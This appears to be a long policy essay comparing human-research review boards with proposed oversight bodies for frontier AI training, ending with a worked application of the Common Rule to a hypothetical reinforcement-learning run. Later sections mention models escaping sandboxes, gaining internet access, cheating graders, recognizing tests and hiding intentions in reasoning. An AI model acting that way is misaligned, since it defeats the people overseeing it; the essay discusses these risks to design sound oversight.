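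The case is also weaker evidence against boards than people often assume, because the board had let the study go ahead and the delay came from OHRP, the federal office above it. The case helps explain why boards are cautious, since a board that saw OHRP overturn a sensible decision to waive requirements would be less likely to waive them next time.

OHRP had stopped another intensive-care study in 2002. Researchers had enrolled 400 of a planned 1,000 patients in a trial of how much fluid to give people on ventilators when two doctors complained that the group's previous trial had been unethical. A panel of scientists unanimously praised both trials and recommended restarting, but OHRP refused. A second panel cleared the study about a year after it stopped. Astral Codex Ten blames this delay for thousands of deaths but gives no calculation, nor does it say how much the better fluid treatment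 reduced mortality, which Whitney and Schneider's formula requires.

### Mission creep

Critics use "mission creep" to mean that boards now review studies and risks they were never meant to handle. The charge is only partly fair for surveys and interviews, because the Public Health Service said in 1966 that its policy covered the social and behavioural sciences. But a system built around medical injury fits this work badly. *From anonymity to “open doors”* lists the extension to social science among the standard complaints against boards, along with the charge that they care mostly about documentation.

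Hunter names *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (2011), by Zachary Schrag, as one of several works that took Whitney and Schneider's argument much further than they did. Deaths from delay are a strange argument for freeing social scientists from review, since delaying an oral history project by two months is unlikely to cause deaths. A much more convincing argument is that interviews carry little risk and adults can decide for themselves whom to talk to. The revised Common Rule reflects much of this argument, since it excludes oral history and exempts many surveys.

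Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, argue that things have since got worse. They are a Yale imaging researcher, a Rutgers psychologist, a Chicago neurobiologist and a psychiatrist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They call the period since about 2020 "hyper-protectionism", and they think review now harms research much more than it helps the people being studied.

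Their evidence is mostly stories, several of them about themselves:

- Peggy Mason wanted to test whether lightning had permanently changed the nerves of students struck on a hiking trip. The students would be on campus for only a limited time, and approval never came.
- Mason also worked with a woman called Kim, a law graduate who can't feel touch or pain and wanted her name in the published research. One board insisted on calling her "AA".
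- Evan Morris applied in 2006 to be a subject in his own brain-scanning study so that his students could watch. The board asked how he would get consent from himself, and approved it after the semester had ended.
- Lee Jussim and a colleague went through six months and three investigations at Rutgers after someone complained about "biased" questions in a survey on extreme political views.

Kim's case is the most embarrassing for the boards. They are supposed to show respect for persons, and one of them overruled an informed adult about the use of her own name. But the stories come from people with grievances, and we don't have the boards' side. Morris's own case dates from 2006, well before the supposed new era, and he and his co-authors don't count the studies researchers have abandoned.

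Rutgers had to respond to a complaint from a survey participant, but six months seems disproportionate for some questions about politics. Morris and colleagues also cite two former board chairs at the University of Redlands, who describe boards obstructing research for ideological reasons or to protect a university's reputation. Rutgers has told Jussim to stop recruiting for unfunded surveys when he was about to exceed the number of participants in his protocol. Exceeding that number can matter in a drug trial, where each participant takes a risk, but it is no reason to stop recruiting for a harmless questionnaire.

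Review of interviews can conflict with academic freedom. Morris and colleagues quote Richard Shweder, who argued in 2006 that the federal government has no authority to tell researchers without federal grants to stop talking to people and publishing what they say. That is a good argument against a federal rule covering all interviews, but less clearly one against a private university setting conditions for its own staff.

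Mission creep may occur even when everyone acts in good faith. Levari and colleagues asked people to act as mock review boards and gradually reduced the share of unethical proposals they saw. The reviewers kept flagging about the same percentage, so they must have been objecting to increasingly mild problems. Real boards may do the same as researchers learn to avoid the worst designs.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

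If a board approves a study that kills someone, reporters can name the victim and investigators can read the board's files, whereas patients who die because a board delayed a good treatment by three months never learn that it could have come sooner. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that the system prevents visible harm at the expense of invisible harm. A board member who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore ask for more changes, and the suspensions of 1998–2001 gave universities a strong reason to support her.

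The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten wanted to record how often his hospital's screening questionnaire for bipolar disorder agreed with doctors' diagnoses. The review board demanded 27 changes and argued about whether patients had to sign in pen, though the ward allowed them only pencils. His team gave up, and nobody will blame the board for any wrong diagnoses the study might have prevented. As far as he knows, the hospital still uses the questionnaire without knowing whether it works.

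Whitney's book goes much further, according to the same review, and claims that the stricter system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Nobody has measured the first number, and the second can't be very reliable if changing one input can more than triple the estimate for a single famous trial.

A different problem with Pearce's evidence on deaths is that most of it concerns the approval of drugs for sale. For example, he cites a median lag of 1,004 days between American and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases, which would exist even without American review boards.

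Defenders can also reply that the harm boards prevent is just as invisible as the harm they cause. Hunter describes researchers on a multi-country study who complained that a committee in New Zealand was overzealous. He says it could equally be true that only the New Zealand committee had noticed the risks.

If people stop volunteering after a scandal, every trial slows down, including the ones that would have saved lives. Morris and colleagues accept that research could collapse if volunteers lost their trust in it. Pearce replies that people lose trust because of secrecy and deception more than because of injuries, so openness would do more good than caution. He may be right about cases where researchers explain a risk honestly and a volunteer is harmed anyway, but volunteers would probably still be put off if deaths became much more common, however openly researchers reported them.

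### Exemptions, deadlines, appeals and publication

The simplest way to reduce delays for low-risk research is to exempt it from board review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that the exempt category suits most social and behavioural studies but that institutions underuse it. Even exempt studies usually wait for someone to confirm that they are exempt, and at UT Southwestern the monthly median wait ranged from 9 to 25 days.

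Letting researchers decide for themselves whether their studies are exempt would save that time, but it would mean trusting the person who most wants the study to start. An institution could check a random sample of those decisions afterwards, which seems reasonable for questionnaires but a terrible idea for drug studies.

Morris and colleagues propose ten principles, which they call the Mudd Code. One would limit every review to about three weeks, half the 2022 median for full-board approval. Boards would ignore this deadline if nothing happened when they missed it. But if a late study automatically counted as approved, an overworked board could let a dangerous trial through by falling behind. It might work better to limit only the days a study spends with the board, and to send late cases to another board.

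An appeal would help researchers whose board is wrong. It would have to cover demands for changes as well as refusals, because boards refuse few studies. It would also have to be quick. The ventilator researchers had something like an appeal when the first panel cleared their trial, but they still waited about a year because OHRP didn't have to accept the panel's advice.

The Mudd Code relies more on publicity. Boards would record their meetings and open them to the public, reviewers would sign their comments, and each institution would publish its review times and approval figures every year. Boards would also have to tie every demand to one of the three Belmont principles, and a science advocate would attend meetings to argue for the value of the research.

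Publishing the figures is an easy improvement, and several universities already publish some of them. Publishing decisions with reasons would do more, because boards could learn from one another's precedents and outsiders could see what boards refuse. Signed comments would discourage silly demands, but they are riskier because they might also discourage a junior member from objecting to a powerful colleague's trial. Companies would object to open meetings about unpublished drugs.

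The code's last principle would stop boards from reassessing science that other experts have already reviewed. This would avoid a lot of tedious argument, but boards often can't judge a risk without judging the science. For example, the danger of hexamethonium was in the scientific literature, and the Bayview board needed someone to search for it.

Results so far are mixed on whether using a single board for studies at many sites saves time. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found that central approval of an observational brain-injury study took a median of 138 days, compared with 50 for local approval. Many of the centrally reviewed sites also needed local review, and countries differ in other ways, so centralizing may not have caused the delay. American trials of COVID-19 treatments had to use a single board, yet many sites kept extra local reviews, according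 to *ACTIV trials*. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say which approach is more efficient or gives better reviews.

Pearce would end boards' veto over trials with terminally ill patients. The board would make sure patients had complete and clear information, and each patient would then decide whether to join. He points out that the law already lets dying people refuse treatment or enter a hospice, so it seems odd to treat them as incapable of choosing a trial. Independent monitors could still stop a trial that was doing harm.

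This argument is strong when everyone knows roughly what the risks are, but weaker when the researchers have missed one, as they did with Ellen Roche, because people can't weigh a danger nobody has told them about. A board with no power to refuse could still find the danger and add it to the consent form, but could not make the researchers lower the dose.

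## Designs on paper for boards that review AI development

Like Pearce, people who design review boards for AI have to decide whether a board should have the power to refuse approval or only advise, and some leave the question open. They also disagree about whether the board should belong to the company or the government, and whether it should first review a model before training or only before release.

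Most of these designs borrow as much from elsewhere as from the IRB. Several take from the IRB only the general idea that a developer should need permission before doing something dangerous, an idea just as familiar in aviation and nuclear power.

### Boards for consumer research

Calo's *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), an early proposal to bring review boards into companies, dealt with marketing. It noted that a university psychologist must justify an experiment to an IRB beforehand, while a company can run the same experiment on thousands of customers, for profit, without asking anyone.

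Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried that a company might combine two practices he had seen in the news. Target, the American retailer, had worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and sent them adverts for baby products. Food manufacturers were working hard to engineer foods that people crave. A company that did both might, for example, work out when a dieter's willpower was weakest and advertise junk food to her then.

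Under Calo's proposal, the government or industry would first commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, along the lines of the Belmont Report. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to help customers and look harder at suspicious ones. Calo's example of a suspicious project is a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through adverts before they demand a refund.

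Calo did not want companies to follow the IRB rules. He argued that firms have to move quickly, keep trade secrets and satisfy investors, and that IRBs had plenty of critics even in universities. But his committee lacks most of what gives an IRB its authority. It has no outside member, and he does not say whether managers could go ahead with a project it objected to.

One advantage of a committee this weak is that companies might agree to have it. It could warn them about projects likely to cause a scandal, and Calo suggested that a good enough committee might protect a company from some regulatory action. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* quotes him as saying that Facebook would have "fared better" with such a committee after its experiment on users' emotions, because it would have had established criteria and a record of why it approved the study. That record would have helped Facebook defend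 itself, but it is less clear that the committee would have helped the users, since it might have approved the experiment anyway.

Like an IRB, Calo's committee would protect the people researchers study. It would have little reason to object to a model that could help someone attack a power grid if the developer built it without experimenting on customers.

### A committee modelled on biosafety

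Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, complained that many people had called for AI review boards without saying how one would work. Jordan, who chaired a centre for public administration at Virginia Tech, compared three kinds of committee that American research institutions already had: IRBs, committees that oversee animal experiments, and institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review work with recombinant DNA and dangerous microbes.

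She took two ideas from IRBs, a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report and a system of assurances to the government. She also wanted a public register of AI projects, like the registers of clinical trials. She pointed out that drug companies already register their trials, in response to the possible objection that a register would expose companies' secrets. Finally, she wanted technical experts to have real power, as vets do on animal committees.

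But she thought IBCs were probably the best model overall, and her main reasons are good. IBCs grew out of a fear much closer to the fear about AI. In the mid-1970s, scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research because they could not foresee what the altered organisms might do. If something escaped from the laboratory, it could harm people who had nothing to do with the experiment. An IBC therefore spends much of its time on containment, while an IRB is mostly concerned with what researchers will do to their subjects. Many IBCs also review research that someone could later misuse as a weapon, a danger IRBs are supposed to ignore.

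IBCs also have more specific rules about risk, which sort microbes and toxins into four groups by how much harm they could do and experiments into six levels of review. Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it requires approval from both the IBC and the director of NIH, while buying genetically modified rodents is usually exempt. Jordan hoped that clear categories would spare AI researchers the inconsistency of IRBs, which can make very different demands when the rules are vague about risk. For example, 43 Veterans Affairs clinics handled the same observational study in four different ways.

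She proposed four risk groups for AI programs:

- Group 1 poses no threat to the welfare of people or animals, or to people's ability to make decisions. A game that adjusts itself to the player belongs here.
- Group 2 could do limited harm if nobody takes precautions in time. Her examples are autocorrect that makes people worse at writing, and diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it.
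- Group 3 could do significant harm, so developers should work on countermeasures at the same time. She mentions AI that forms emotional bonds with people, as in the film *AI*.
- Group 4 could do irreparable harm, and countermeasures are a long way off. Her example is a superintelligent system that copies itself and escapes human control.

A parallel set of groups for autonomous machines runs from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoid robots.

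AI is much harder to sort into these groups than microbes are. Biologists can often place a microbe by its virulence, how it spreads and whether there is a vaccine. A committee reviewing a plan to train a new model has to guess what the model will be able to do. Even a finished chatbot could fall into Group 1, 2 or 3, depending on who uses it and for what.

Jordan then adapted the six levels of review:

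| Review required | Jordan's examples |
|---|---|
| None | Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems; buying a commercial AI product to study it |
| Researcher notifies the committee before starting | Taking apart an existing system in a laboratory to learn how it works |
| Committee approves before the start | Testing a new learning algorithm without involving people or animals |
| Committee and an IRB or animal committee approve, and a federal committee advises | Pilot studies with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
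| Committee reviews, and a federal committee advises on matters such as containment | Releasing a system that can copy or correct itself into a loosely controlled network |
| Committee and federal committee both review | Deploying a system without a reliable way to correct it or shut it down |

Most of these examples involve deploying a system or testing it on people, and none involves training a large model. Her committee reviews research before it begins, so it would presumably review a training run, but it is unclear from the table how much review the run would get.

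Jordan's committee would have at least seven members, who together know about AI design and programming, and at least one must come from outside the institution. The IBC she modelled it on needs only five members, but two must be outsiders, so her larger committee could be less independent. It would consider how a project might cause harm, and stay out of disputes about research methods or the value of AI research in general. That would shorten meetings, though it's hard to judge the danger of a training run without asking about methods, such as whether the model will have internet access.

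Jordan would also add a member to speak for the AI as systems become more capable. Another proposal would use an IRB-like policy to protect AI systems themselves from harmful experiments.

Jordan gives her committees powers similar to those of existing ones, which implies that researchers would need approval before starting work at the higher levels. The federal committee would copy the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, one of the bodies that approved Jesse Gelsinger's trial. Jordan writes that this national level of review ended in April 2019, six months before she published, when NIH turned the committee into a forum for discussing new technologies. She still counts the forum as an extra check on risky research, but it is a weaker precedent than the old committee.

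Jordan also left open who should answer for a mistake, including whether an official who approved a harmful project could go to jail. She warned that a committee would have too little power to police anyone without a strong agency behind it, and that researchers who have no proper way to appeal become frustrated and evade the rules. Universities sign assurances to get federal grants, but a privately funded frontier developer would need another reason to obey, such as a law.

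### Company ethics boards and the power to refuse

A company can set up an ethics board without waiting for Congress and decide how much power to give it. The board might only advise the directors or interpret the company's principles. It might also review every new model before release, somewhat like an IRB, but one that considers harm to anyone, including people who have never used the model.

Whether such a board can refuse anything depends on its legal form. If its members are employees, senior managers can usually ignore them, replace them or close the board. But employees have a big advantage over outsiders in that they know the company and can learn in casual conversation what a formal request for documents might miss.

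The company could instead sign a contract with an outside board and promise to follow its decisions. But if it broke the contract, a court would usually order it to pay compensation rather than force it to keep its promise. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model might choose to pay, especially since it's hard to say how much money an ethics board loses when a company ignores it.

Rights are easier to enforce if the company writes them into its charter or attaches them to a special class of shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used special shares to let an outside trust elect a growing number of its directors. The trust can therefore influence who runs Anthropic, but choosing directors is different from refusing a particular training run. To match the IRB's veto, a company's charter would have to say that no frontier run may start without the review board's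 approval.

Few companies are likely to volunteer for a board with a binding veto. Their directors would give up control over the business's most important decisions to people who may know less about the technology and have nothing to lose if a competitor gets ahead. An advisory board is easier to accept and still has some influence, because it can publish its advice, its members can resign in protest, and employees who agree with them may leave. But these threats only work on a company that cares about its reputation or fears losing staff. An advisory board is least useful when the directors are determined to go ahead, which is when a veto would matter most.

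Rules of procedure can also decide how strong a board is. Suppose a board has nine members and needs seven votes to act. If a training run needs the board's approval, any three members can block it. If the run goes ahead unless the board objects, any three members can ensure that it does. A company could describe both arrangements as oversight by the same nine people.

A company could protect its board better than the Common Rule protects IRBs. The charter could bar the company from removing members over their decisions, and the company could pay for several years of the board's work in advance so that it can't cut funding after a refusal.

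### Certification that begins before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes taking the decision away from the company altogether. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would certify frontier models, using a procedure based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft as fit to fly.

The scheme would apply to any model a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. No model had been trained with that much computation when the proposal came out. For most projects above the threshold, the agency would set up a certification board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior inspectors and officials. The board could consult other experts. It would review the project at a series of stages, and the developer couldn't start the next stage until the board approved.

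To get approval for training, the developer must describe the model's design and training data, how much computation each stage of training will use, what safety measures it will take, and how it will stop anyone stealing the model. It must also forecast how well the model will do on tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each forecast. The agency authorizes training only after the board finds the forecasts reasonable and the precautions adequate.

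The board can use the forecasts to keep control once training has started. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will score between 40 and 50 percent on a difficult biology test halfway through training, and the model scores 70 percent. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts and might need better security before continuing. The board could pause the run if it thought the agency would not have authorized training based on the new forecasts.

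This arrangement gives developers a reason to be honest. A developer that forecasts too high has to pay for protection it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low may have its run paused. It also addresses a weakness in IRB review, which usually depends on researchers to report problems. The new agency's inspectors would check during training that the developer was keeping its promises. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the usual way of forecasting a model's performance may miss abilities that appear suddenly, which are the ones a board would most want to know about.

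While the model trains, the agency and the developer work out what the developer must prove before deployment. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are extremely specific: emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. After training, the developer runs the agreed tests and argues that the model meets each requirement, and the agency checks the results. If the board is satisfied, the certificate states how the developer may deploy the model.

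*Certified Safe* offers no such list for AI, and describes the difficulty of proving a model safe as perhaps the scheme's most troubling problem. Engineers know a great deal about how planes fail, and they can test emergency lights with a stopwatch. Nobody can yet list everything a model must not do and test for it as reliably. Until somebody can, the board would have to rely heavily on its own judgment, and two competent boards might disagree as often as IRBs do.

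Other problems are more practical. A developer could fake test results or secretly use a model internally before the agency certified it. The threshold will also become less reliable as methods improve, because dangerous models may need less computation and fall below it. *Certified Safe* notes that a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If many companies start training above the threshold, the agency may not have enough staff to review them all. It could also shrink, as OHRP did when it lost most of its staff in 2025.

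The proposal allows a more modest start, in which the agency would first control only release and add approval of training later. That would be easier to set up, but the developer would train and test the model without the agency's oversight.

### Risk assessment first, permission later

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a more gradual route to a veto over training. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment before each run, covering the model's expected capabilities and how they will protect and test it. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment, or outside auditors could do all of it.

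In time, regulators could require companies to get approval before a training run, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a run should not go ahead unless regulators are satisfied that the risk is low enough. The regulator would hold a veto like an IRB's, but Belfield does not propose a committee of any particular size or membership.

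He would use the amount of computation to decide which runs need scrutiny, as *Certified Safe* proposes. He would prefer to go by what a model can do, but people often find that out only after training or even releasing it.

Belfield explains better than most why a company would obey. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make, so governments could require companies to accept the rules before building up large stocks of them. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. A developer without chips can't train the model at all, whereas a university that defies its IRB can still do the research, though it risks its grants.

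Belfield's plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous data centres. He accepts that it would be much less convincing if better methods made large models cheap to train, or if companies could spread a run across many small sites.

He also expects the burden to be small, because only a few companies can do frontier runs, each perhaps once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks before spending so much money. That is a fair argument about the cost of writing the assessment, but waiting for a decision could cost far more. If a regulator took 42 days, the median for full-board IRB approval in 2022, a developer might have to leave very expensive chips idle or find other work for them. The regulator would also face great pressure to approve quickly from a company with more money and probably more experts.

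### Safety cases and who judges them

OpenAI, itself a frontier developer, made a related proposal on 28 September 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer might argue, for instance, that a model cannot reach the internet during training, support this with the results of attempted break-outs, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A good safety case is more useful than test scores alone because a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument.

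OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model does something its developers did not want. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A safety case is also harder to make for training than for deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but during training the system is still changing, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's.

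Under OpenAI's current process, everyone who judges a model's safety belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI decides whether its protections are sufficient, and those decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board of directors, wording that does not make the review mandatory.

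OpenAI's advisory group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Unlike an IRB, the group has no veto. This arrangement may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

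OpenAI has stopped its own training without an outside veto. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had published its proposal on safety cases three days earlier. These pauses must have been expensive, so they are evidence that the company takes some risks seriously. But OpenAI also decided when it had done enough to restart, and a less scrupulous competitor could write its own safety case and find it convincing.

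Buhl and colleagues think governments could also use safety cases in regulation, and Belfield suggests that a developer might submit one before a frontier training run. The developer could prepare much the same document as it would without regulation, but a regulator could say no.

### What the designs take from the IRB

Jordan's design borrows the most from IRBs, including local committees, assurances and an outside member, though she thinks biosafety is the better model. Calo adopts the idea of a committee guided by ethical principles but rejects the rules that go with it. A company ethics board could adopt the veto, if the company were willing to make it enforceable. The designs in *Certified Safe* and Belfield have little in common with IRBs except prior approval. OpenAI's design has even less in common with them, because the company's leadership can approve its own runs.

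The difference affects which lessons from IRBs apply. An in-house committee has the problem Jonathan Green sees in university boards, which depend on the institution whose research they review. A government regulator would avoid that problem but have the same reasons as an IRB to be too cautious. IRBs' excessive attention to consent forms has little bearing on either, since a frontier training run may have no human subjects.

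American drug trials combine the two approaches. A trial can begin only if the FDA allows it, after a review that can take up to 30 days, and an IRB approves it. AI law could likewise require review by a committee inside the company, which knows the details, and by a regulator that can overrule the company. The two reviewers would have to tell each other about any change to the safety conditions, as Jesse Gelsinger's trial showed.

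The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who decides | What they review, and when | Standard | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo | A small committee of employees | New consumer research by companies | Ethical principles written for consumer research | Not specified |
| Jordan | At least seven members, one or more from outside, plus a federal committee for riskier work | AI research, before it starts | Risk of harm, using four risk groups | Apparently yes, for work that needs approval |
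| Company ethics board | Employees or outsiders, as the company chooses | Whatever the company assigns, such as each model release | The company's own principles or policies | Only if the company gives the board enforceable rights |
| *Certified Safe* | Independent experts and government officials | Models above 10²⁶ operations, before, during and after training | Reasonable forecasts and adequate precautions, then a list of requirements for deployment | Yes, by law |
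| Belfield | Outside assessors at first, perhaps a regulator later | Frontier runs, before they start, and later releases too | Risk low enough to satisfy the regulator | Yes, if the government adopts pre-approval |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, with an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee | Frontier reinforcement-learning runs, before they continue | A structured, evidence-based argument about risk | No, the leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations |

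## Applying the federal rule to a training run

None of the proposals for AI review boards applies the Common Rule, as written, to a training run. Applying it to one hypothetical run helps show which parts of the rule would be useful for AI and which make sense only for research on people.

Suppose a frontier developer has a model that already writes good code and plans to train it for another 90 days with reinforcement learning. The model will attempt a huge number of programming and computer-security tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and an automatic grader will score every attempt. The developer hopes the model will learn to do a week of engineering work without help, but it may also learn to break into other companies' computers.

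The Common Rule wouldn't cover this run even if the government paid for it, because the rule protects human subjects and the run has none. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, defines human subjects as identifiable living people who receive the treatment under study or whose identified data or specimens the researchers use. A board that followed the rule would reply, as Cornell's did about the Facebook experiment, that it had nothing to review. The comparison therefore works only if the board considers everyone the run could harm.

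### The submission

The developer would describe in its protocol the starting model, the tasks, the tools the model can use and the amount of computation. It would also state who inside the company may use the checkpoints, the partly trained versions it saves during training.

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training suggest what else a board could ask for. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a developer should:

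- search the training tasks for flaws that reward the model for cheating
- track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run
- stop automatic graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there
- attack the sandbox using checkpoints from frontier runs, and fix any holes
- keep records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

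A board could ask for evidence on each point, such as which model attacked the sandbox and how long it had to try.

The guidelines also call for a "dissent report", according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site. Another team member looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The Common Rule has no such requirement, and IRBs could usefully copy the idea. If someone at Johns Hopkins had been responsible for arguing that hexamethonium was dangerous, they would probably have searched the literature. But an employee may go easy on a colleague's project, so it would be better for the board to choose who writes the report.

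### Who would vote

The Common Rule would allow a board made up of four of the developer's engineers and one outside non-scientist. The engineers could always outvote the outsider, who might not understand the sandbox well enough to argue with them.

The rule's ban on conflicting interests would not help much, because a salary does not count as a conflicting interest. Employees of a frontier developer often also own shares in it, and a successful model could make those shares far more valuable. Excluding every shareholder would make the board more independent, but it would also remove most of the people who know how the run works.

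OpenAI's guidelines give the decision to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that each of them can veto a run. This is stricter than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Under majority voting, they would stop the run half the time. If any one of them could veto it, they would stop it seven times out of eight, but they would also block more good runs.

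These reviewers are not independent, however. They all work for the same company and know how much it wants the model, and the chief executive can presumably replace them. A better board would have a majority of technically qualified outsiders with no shares in the developer. The developer's engineers could still explain the run and answer questions without voting, as the Common Rule already allows for members with a conflict of interest.

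### The approval criteria

Several of the conditions for approval carry over easily to a training run. Minimizing risk through sound design could mean cutting the model off from the internet, which OpenAI now considers the responsible way to train frontier models. Monitoring data to keep subjects safe becomes monitoring what the model does. Fair selection of subjects becomes fair distribution of risk. For example, a small hospital with old computers is at greater risk from a hacking model than the developer is, and it gets none of the profit.

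Consent is much harder to apply to a training run. If the model escapes, it could harm anyone with a computer, so the developer can't ask everyone at risk for consent beforehand or let them withdraw. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board can grant a general waiver of consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk. Applied literally, the rule would force the board to refuse every dangerous run, whatever the precautions. Some people who fear AI might welcome that, but the board could not weigh a dangerous run's risks against its benefits.

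Governments let companies build dams and nuclear reactors without asking everyone who lives nearby, so the lack of individual consent can't be a decisive objection. But an IRB decides only whether it is reasonable to ask people to take a risk, while a board for AI would also have to accept the risk on behalf of strangers. That is a good reason to demand a higher standard of safety and to have the government, rather than the developer, choose the board.

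### Harm to everyone else

The Common Rule's comparison of risks and benefits leaves out most of what people fear from AI, partly because it counts only risks to subjects. If the model broke out of the sandbox and shut down a hospital's computers, the shutdown would be a direct effect of the run, but the patients would not be subjects.

The exclusion of long-range effects causes the second problem. If the run went perfectly and a criminal used the finished model to attack the same hospital a year later, a board would probably have to ignore that harm too. Deleting the exclusion would not be enough, because the patients still would not be research subjects.

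Rahimzadeh and colleagues worry about the same exclusion in clinical trials that test or use AI. AI can harm whole communities, for example through bias, and the exclusion could stop IRBs from considering such harms, though IRBs may interpret it differently. Some scholars therefore think IRBs may be the wrong bodies to oversee these trials. This argument is stronger for a frontier run, where nearly everyone at risk is an outsider.

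But the exclusion also stops board members from refusing work because they dislike its political effects. Without any limit on which effects count, a board could block a run because it expected AI to cause unemployment. The developer could never prove the board wrong, and elected politicians should settle that question.

A reasonable compromise would be a fixed list of severe harms that the board must consider, wherever and whenever they might happen. It could include loss of control over the model, attacks on computer systems, help with biological weapons, and theft of the model. The list would leave out some slow and serious harms, and someone would have to update it as new dangers appeared, but it would still be much better than the present exclusion or no limit at all.

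### Changes during the run

The rule that changes need new approval would be hard to apply to a training run, because a reinforcement-learning team might want to change something every week. Engineers fix broken tasks, add harder ones, and adjust the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.

Suppose the team makes 12 changes during the 90-day run, and that training stops for 14 days while the board reviews each one. Review would add 12 × 14 = 168 days. If the board had approved a range of settings in advance, and ten of the changes fell within it, only two would need review, adding 28 days. A small panel that was always available might also decide faster. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

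| Arrangement | Changes reviewed | Days for each | Days added | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board reviews every change | 12 | 14 | 168 | 258 days |
| Approved range covers ten changes | 2 | 14 | 28 | 118 days |
| Standing panel reviews every change | 12 | 2 | 24 | 114 days |
| Standing panel and approved range | 2 | 2 | 4 | 94 days |

The first arrangement nearly triples the length of the run, and few developers would accept it. The delay could be shorter if training continued under the old settings while the board considered the new ones, as a medical study can. It could be longer if the board kept sending applications back.

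IRBs already approve ranges of a sort. For example, a dose-finding trial can get approval for a series of increasing doses, as Jesse Gelsinger's trial did. The weakness is that researchers may not stay within what the board approved, so somebody has to check. The FDA said Gelsinger's test results should have kept him out of the trial.

The Common Rule requires boards to have written procedures for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to verify that nothing important has changed. Verification would be much easier for a training run than for a hospital study, because software can record every setting. If the developer couldn't edit the records, an inspector could compare them with the approved range every day.

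The approved range should cover routine settings, since a small cut in the learning rate doesn't justify two weeks of committee review. It should exclude anything that gives the model more access or weakens the controls on it. Giving the model a new tool, connecting it to the internet, turning off a monitor or exceeding the planned computation should need fresh approval.

Even so, a run can become more dangerous without anyone changing a setting, because the model changes as it trains. The Common Rule would treat the run as the same approved study throughout. A board for AI should therefore also set limits on the model's capabilities. If the model exceeded a limit on its ability to break into computer systems, for example, training would stop until the board approved the rest of the run.

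### When training should stop

An IRB can suspend a study if researchers aren't following its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The first ground would work equally well for a training run, but waiting for serious harm would mean acting too late. A board should be able to act on a near miss, such as the model getting out of its sandbox without damaging anything, or engineers finding a hole in the sandbox that the model could have used.

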